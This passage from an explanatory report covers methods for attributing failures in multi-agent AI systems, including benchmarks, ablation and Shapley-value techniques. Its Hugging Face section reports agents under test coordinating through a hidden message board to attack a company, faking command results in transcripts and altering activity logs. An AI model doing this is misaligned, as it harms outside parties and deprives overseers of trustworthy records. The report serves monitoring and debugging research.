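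Early mistakes are particularly hard to find in some systems. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor plan may not cause a visible problem until much later. The low early accuracy matters because most of Magentic-One's decisive mistakes occur early.

### The newest results on Who&When

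TraceElephant builds on Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams and 58 from Magentic-One, whose designers chose its team by hand. Its traces record what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. Chen and colleagues examined these cases and concluded that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. A monitor that identified the step responsible with well above 79% accuracy would therefore probably be guessing some labels correctly or using regularities in how people assigned them.

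Three papers from August to October 2026 tested newer models on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked each model directly to identify the mistake. Bakish and colleagues first turned the trace into a graph, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked how each agent used the information it received.

| Method | Model | Automatic teams: agent / step | Hand-designed team: agent / step |
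|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% / 50.8% | 57.1% / 25.0% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Direct question | Sonnet 5 | 57.1% / 42.9% | 67.9% / 28.6% |
| Direct question | Opus 4.8 | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
| Direct question | Opus 5 | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |
| Influence graph | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% / 54.8% | 55.2% / 24.1% |
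| Influence graph | Opus 5 | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% |
| BLADE | Jev | 66.7% / 54.0% | 58.6% / 31.0% |

The table isn't enough to rank the three methods. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 63 and 28 runs, so one run would change a score for the hand-designed team by 3.6 points. Bakish and colleagues also got a very different result for Opus 5 on that team. When they gave it the whole log at once, it identified the responsible agent in only 50.0% of runs. The two groups probably used different prompts or settings as well as different runs.

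Still, when asked directly, newer models do clearly better than GPT-4o did. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o's published step accuracy on Who&When as 12.5% to 13.5%. Better methods account for some of the progress. Bakish and colleagues report that an older method, A2P, reached 47.5% on the automatic teams and 29.3% on the hand-designed team with GPT-4o. Their own method with Opus 5 also scored 29.3% on the hand-designed team.

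Bakish and colleagues' method imitates how engineers debug a system. One language model groups the steps into larger actions and records what each action received and produced. It links two actions when the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A second model starts near the visible error and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the original log that the error was already there.

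With Opus 5 and the automatic teams, step accuracy rose from 46.4% with the plain log to 55.2% with the full method, or 11 more correct runs out of 125. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which adds no information, was alone enough to raise it to 48.8%. For the older Sonnet 4, the same grouping raised accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. A low score can therefore mean that the model had trouble reading the log rather than that the log lacked the answer. The full method came within three steps of the labelled mistake in 84% of the runs, which may be close enough to save a developer time.

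Guo and colleagues focus on the difference between passing on an error and introducing one. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A list of who used whose output would link all these steps without showing where the error began. BLADE therefore works in three stages:

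1. Estimate which earlier steps each step relies on.
2. At the most likely links, classify whether the agent used its source correctly, misread it, repeated an earlier error or repaired one.
3. Give these findings to the model together with the whole trace, and ask for the decisive step. The model may overrule the findings.

The links alone gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues found that adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on each of the four sets of runs where they tested this. They estimate that the whole 1,228-run experiment cost about $1.90 in model fees, so a monitor could check every failed run cheaply.

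Most of those runs came from Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor in which researchers insert an error into a run, so they can reliably label where it occurs. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, compared with 31.0% of those with natural failures. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but the two sets of runs also differ in length. BLADE's accuracy was only 56.1% on runs with inserted errors and more than seven agent steps.

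Guo and colleagues also found that the logs in Who&When Pro can reveal which step contains the inserted error. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of its instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs (78%), only the step with the inserted error didn't match this record. A program could have found the error in those runs by comparing two fields. Guo and colleagues removed this record and similar clues before testing, but other results on the benchmark are hard to interpret unless the researchers removed them too.

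Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may contain information about failures that its answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small language model, as it read the traces of automatic teams. The classifier found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the test runs, while prompting the model directly found it in 14.3% at best. But only the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur, as well as what they look like.

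### When experts disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer, consisting of one agent and one step. But benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Suppose a search agent invents a fact and a checking agent approves it. Chen and colleagues blame the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until the approval. In Who&When, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, so the search agent is to blame if the run would have succeeded with the right fact. The same run can therefore have different labels in the two benchmarks, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

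People may also disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code, so only the first considers the decision to write code a mistake.

To measure how much experts disagree, one study had three of them independently mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

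These percentages look much worse than the agreement in TraceElephant, but the experts had a different task. They could mark as many steps as they liked, including minor mistakes, while the TraceElephant developers had to choose the one decisive step. Experts who disagree about minor mistakes may still agree about the decisive one.

The benchmark samples several answers from a language model and ranks the steps by how often the model names them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that most experts marked come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatic teams and 0.44 on hand-designed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining answers from three different models raised the best scores to 0.82 and 0.50.

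From this, In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures and that earlier benchmarks understated this ability. The evidence supports part of this claim, because a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct penalises a model for an answer that a reasonable expert might give. But a score of 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and it doesn't measure how often a developer who followed the ranking would have fixed the system.

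A monitor should report several explanations when a missing input leaves two of them open, and also when two experts disagree about who should have caught an error. In the first case, a better log may show which explanation is right. Recording more won't settle the experts' disagreement, but the engineers can settle it by deciding in advance which agent is responsible for which checks.

### The Hugging Face investigation

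Investigators faced a much larger attribution problem in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many communicated through a message board that one of them had set up in a shared software repository. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that only one or two agents carried out the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

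Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents were copies of the same few models, and some had identical tasks, so the total traffic on the board could not have shown which copies took part. The investigators needed records of individual agents, so they used more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

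Even with these records, the investigators had trouble identifying the agents. The agents chose their own names, and the investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work on the board. The agent that started the board had a similar name and the same task. The investigators also had to ask for more complete data, which OpenAI provided during that visit.

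Besides the main message board, agents also used smaller ones, and the investigators say a small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from their data. They analysed only agents that had used the main board at some point. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, so the count can't include agents that became involved later. The investigators also had to reconstruct message times, which may be slightly wrong.

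The three people had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figure of 700 therefore depends partly on language models reading traces, a method that makes many mistakes on the benchmarks. The benchmark scores don't measure how accurately models decide whether an agent took part, though this is probably easier than finding the decisive step in a failed run.

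Some agents also tampered with the records. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents deliberately faked results in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. For example, one agent appeared to run a command that included a pause, but the result came back immediately. All the faked results the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. Agents also changed some activity logs, but the investigators found no successful edits to the source of the transcripts. A trace is much weaker evidence if the agents it describes can write to it, so engineers need to store it where the agents have no access.

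The main organiser's influence is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. An agent that received an assignment might also have done the same thing without it.

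## What does switching components off and on reveal?

If engineers can rerun a system, they can find out what an agent would have done without an assignment by switching off the agent that sent it. This also changes the inference problem, because an experimenter can choose which components contribute to each run instead of having to accept whatever mixture reaches the microphones, as the observer at the party does.

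Each run then counts as a channel. The experimenter writes the mixing matrix, putting a one wherever a component was on and a zero wherever it was off. The unknown list s contains the components' effects. The experimenter can add channels by doing more runs and can choose the runs so that none is redundant.

### Seven modules, three tests

Suppose one of seven modules may be faulty, and the engineer has a reliable spare for each. Testing the modules one at a time could take seven tests. *Group testing*, which checks several components at once, needs only three:

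1. Number the modules in binary, from 001 to 111.
2. For each of the three digits, run the system with the original modules that have a 1 in that place and spares for the rest.
3. Write 1 if the run fails and 0 if it works. Together, the results give the number of the faulty module, or 000 if there is no fault.

| Digit | Original modules in the run | Module 5 faulty | Modules 1 and 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
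| First | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 |

If module 5 is faulty, the results are 101, which is 5 in binary. If modules 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results are 011, so an engineer who assumes a single fault will replace module 3, which works. A fourth test, with module 3 as the only original, succeeds and exposes the mistake. Modules 4 to 7 have already passed the first test, so modules 1 and 2 must be faulty.

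More faults require more tests. A set of m tests has 2^m possible patterns of results, so it can distinguish at most 2^m possibilities. Seven modules with at most one fault give eight possibilities, which three tests are exactly enough to distinguish. With up to two faults there are 29 possibilities, so the engineer needs at least five tests. In large systems, the minimum for k faults among n modules grows roughly as k·log(n/k), the same rate as in compressed sensing. For 1,000 modules it is 10 tests for one fault, 19 for up to two and 78 for up to ten. An engineer who repeatedly halves a failing group until one module is left can find ten faults among 1,000 modules in about 110 tests.

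These numbers assume that a faulty module makes every run fail, whatever the other modules do.

### Regression on random ablations

A filter in a neural network is rarely just working or broken, so researchers ask how much it contributes to an output. They switch it off, often by setting its weights to zero, which they call *ablation*. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR that ablates many components at once. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

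1. Set the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero.
2. Record the network's margin on one image, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this many times with different random selections.
4. Use linear regression to give each component a number, so that the numbers of the components left on, plus a constant, come as close as possible to the recorded margins.

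| Network | Components (n) | Share ablated in each run | Runs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

Each network had more runs than components, so the regression wasn't underdetermined and didn't need sparsity.

Shah and colleagues then predicted the margins for new random ablations. On the CIFAR-10 network, predicted and actual margins had a correlation of 0.74 with 10% of the components off, and 0.68 with 15% off. On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on ablating one component at a time. The regression therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ResNet-50 margins (the square of the correlation), and single ablations for about 12%. Single ablations predict poorly what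 happens when more than 1,100 filters are off at once, but the regression also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Shah and colleagues also tested COAR on a fault they had planted. They added a blue square to half of the airplane images in a network's training data. Adding the square to other images then lowered the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they selected 25 filters, about 1% of the total. Ablating these filters removed most of the fault, raising accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changing accuracy on normal images by no more than 1%. Other filters may also carry the fault.

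### Effects that depend on several components

COAR's regression adds up separate effects, so it misses effects that depend on a combination. In the earlier alarm example, components 1 and 3 each supplied one unit to the channel connected to the alarm. Let z₁ and z₃ be 1 when the component is on and −1 when it is off, and let the output be 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. An alarm that sounds above 0.5, for which either component is enough, has the output

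¾ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₃ − ¼z₁z₃.

An alarm that sounds above 1.5 needs both components, and its output is

¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₃ + ¼z₁z₃.

The separate effects are the same in both formulas. The *interaction*, the term with both components, is negative when the components can replace each other and positive when each depends on the other.

Any output that depends on n switches has a formula of this kind, but with up to 2ⁿ terms. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few switches. Their switches are parts of a language model's input, such as words, which they hide behind a mask. Their method is a more elaborate group test:

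1. Choose masks that sort the terms into 256 groups, so that the model's outputs reveal the total of each group.
2. Repeat the runs after switching selected words in every mask. A term changes sign if this switches an odd number of its words.
3. If a group contains only one large term, use its pattern of sign changes to work out which words it involves.
4. Sort the terms in three different ways, and subtract each identified term from the other groups it belongs to. This may leave another large term on its own, so return to step 3.

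The sign changes do the same job as the binary digits in the test of seven modules. Kang and colleagues take the patterns from an error-correcting code, which engineers normally use to send messages over noisy connections.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, although there are about 79 million possible interactions of up to five inputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need only about 50% more runs. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of new masks up to 20% better than methods that treat each input separately. It can fail if many interactions matter.

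In one case study, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. A standard method attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with words such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly. This is good evidence for the interaction because replacing words is a different intervention from the masking that SPEX used to find it.

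A newer method, *ProxySPEX*, needs about a tenth as many runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when several inputs interact strongly, smaller sets of the same inputs usually do too. When they removed one input from a strong interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time, on average. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs under random masks and reads the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a sparse linear regression.

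The trees work less well if the smaller sets have no effect. For example, an alarm that sounds only when exactly one of components 1 and 3 is on has the output ½ − ½z₁z₃. Neither component has a separate effect that could help the method find the interaction.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered history questions. Heads in the first three layers contributed mostly separately, but interactions between heads mattered much more in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer. A list of separate contributions may therefore describe early layers fairly well but mislead about later ones. Using the interactions to decide which heads to remove gave higher accuracy than using the linear regression or choosing the best of 5,000 random selections.

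### Removing one component or trying every order

The *Shapley value* takes interactions into account but still gives each component a single number. Imagine switching on the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the output changes when each one joins. A component's Shapley value is its average change:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)]

The sum covers all n! orders, P is the set of components already on when component i is switched on, and f is the output when only the listed components are on.

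When either component alone can set off the alarm, the first to join sets it off and the second adds nothing. Each component comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. *Leave-one-out*, which removes one component at a time, gives each a score of 0 because the other still sets off the alarm.

| | Either component is enough | Both components are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
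| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −¼ | +¼ |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with everything on and the output with everything off, which is 1 for both alarms. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for one alarm and 2 for the other. But an engineer who wants to know whether removing one component would silence the alarm can use the leave-one-out scores and not the Shapley values, which are the same for both alarms.

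Leave-one-out also requires far fewer evaluations. For five agents, it needs only the full system and five reduced versions, while exact Shapley values can require all 32 combinations.

### How the choice of method changes the answer for agents

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on systems of four or five agents using GPT-5.4. The agents did crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research and programming. Depending on the system, they worked independently, shared findings with each other, took instructions from an additional orchestrator, or both shared findings and took instructions. The team scored the agents on 100 tasks from each benchmark and ran each system three times.

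Leave-one-out and Shapley values ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the type of intervention. Part of this agreement came from agents that the system couldn't do without, such as the only one able to write the program. When the researchers kept such agents on in every combination, the correlation for the others fell by an average of 0.11. Computing Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out.

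The office system had two agents with the same role. As in the alarm example, leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while Shapley values also counted the agents' contributions to smaller teams. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.10 to 0.50, but on all four benchmarks, changing the highest-ranked agents led to similar results whichever ranking was used.

How an experimenter alters an agent can matter more than how the scores are averaged. In the crafting game, removing agents assigned much of the importance to the orchestrator because the system depended on it. Replacing each agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B spread the importance more evenly, since the orchestrator still did its job. The team then improved the instructions of one agent. Average success was 48.0% when they chose that agent by testing improved instructions with leave-one-out, and 44.2% when they chose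 it by removing agents. An engineer deciding which agent's instructions to rewrite should therefore measure the effect of rewriting them.

The scores also depend on the outcome being measured, and an agent can have a positive score for one outcome and a negative score for another. In a medical system built on GPT-5-mini, replacing the specialist agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by six percentage points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by one point and the ethics score by eight.

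### Attribution for more than a million users

Trying all combinations is impossible for a million agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the *Aumann–Shapley value*, which raises all activities from zero to their actual levels together, instead of switching components on one by one. Each component's share is the sum of its small effects along the way:

φᵢ = sᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂sᵢ)(τs) dτ

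Here sᵢ is the activity of component i, and τ is the fraction of its final level that each activity has reached. Suppose the output is s₁·s₃ and both activities end at 1. At fraction τ, a small increase in s₁ raises the output by τ times that increase. This multiplier averages ½ as τ goes from 0 to 1, and the same holds for s₃, so each component receives half of the output.

The paper applies this to 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky and five topics, over 14 days in April 2026. The method starts from a formula and doesn't re-run anything with users removed. One such formula measures a topic's popularity by multiplying the users' average reach, posts and replies received, all on logarithmic scales, and then taking the logarithm of the product. Because the formula is known, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds, while estimating ordinary Shapley values from 1,000 samples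 took about 15 minutes.

For a technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, that group received 48%. Much of this increase comes from sampling such visible users. The share of the top 1% still rose by about 20 percentage points when a simple average replaced the popularity formula.

The paper also examines whether multiplying users' shares in a sample by a common factor could give their shares in the full population. It proves that this works for averages but not for every formula. For the other formulas tested, even the best factor left an average error of 10% to 98%.

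The method divides the result of a formula among users, but doesn't show what would have happened if a given user had been absent. An account with many followers can receive credit for a topic it never posted about, because its followers raise the average reach. The paper says that its results aren't causal claims in this sense.

### What an experiment can disturb

Switching a component off can put the system in a state it never normally enters. Suppose a filter's output is added directly to the final score, and is usually close to its average of 5 but is 5.2 for a particular image. Setting the output to zero lowers the score by 5.2, while replacing it with its average lowers the score by only 0.2. The larger drop comes mostly from losing a constant that later layers rely on. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that ablation isn't the same as removal. A large effect may therefore reflect how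 poorly the network works in an unfamiliar state rather than any information the component carried about the image.

Other components may also compensate for a missing one. If the agent that searches for documents is removed, the writer may start searching. Leave-one-out then gives the searcher a score of 0, although it did all the searching in the original run. If either agent alone is enough, Shapley values split the credit equally between them, even though the writer did no searching in that run. Shapley values describe what the agents can do across different combinations, which can differ from what they did in a particular run.

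Random variation makes small effects hard to measure. If a system succeeds 60% of the time with a certain agent and 50% without it, engineers need about 200 runs of each version before the difference is twice its standard error. Lu and colleagues therefore define an agent's contribution as an average over tasks and runs. A single re-run in which the failure disappears is weak evidence, because the failure might have disappeared anyway.

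Some systems can't run without a particular agent. Researchers sometimes give any combination that lacks this agent a score of zero, but this treats an orchestrator that keeps the system running as if it had done the task itself. In live systems, an agent may also have already sent an email or changed a website, and nobody can restore the original situation. Even in TraceElephant, where researchers could replay the runs, short replays helped only slightly.

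Asking a language model what would have happened without an agent takes fewer resources than running the experiment. Lu and colleagues tested this in the crafting game and found that 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong, usually because the model predicted success when the real system failed. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini. These predictions can't replace real experiments, at least for systems of this kind.

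### Influence and fault

Each method attributes something different:

| Method | What it attributes |
|---|---|
| Group testing | Failures, to components that cause them whatever the others do |
| Leave-one-out | The change when one component is missing and all others are present |
| Ablation regression | The average effect of a component when random others are off |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Effects of individual inputs or components and of their combinations |
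| Shapley value | A share of the total effect, averaged over every order of switching on |
| Aumann–Shapley value | A share of a formula's result as all activities rise together |

Except for group testing, these methods measure a component's influence on the output, not its responsibility for a fault. In the earlier case, a search agent invents a fact and a checker approves it. Removing the checker leaves the same wrong answer, so its leave-one-out score is 0, even though it was supposed to catch the error. Removing the search agent may leave no answer, so the run still fails. Removing the agent that writes the answer certainly leaves none, but that agent only reported what it received.

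A more useful experiment is to replace the invented fact with the correct one and change nothing else. If the answer is then right, the wrong answer in that run depended on the searcher's error. The engineers could also make the checker reject the fact and send the searcher to look again. If each change corrects the answer, the engineers have found two ways to prevent the failure, but they can't determine from these results which agent should have prevented it.
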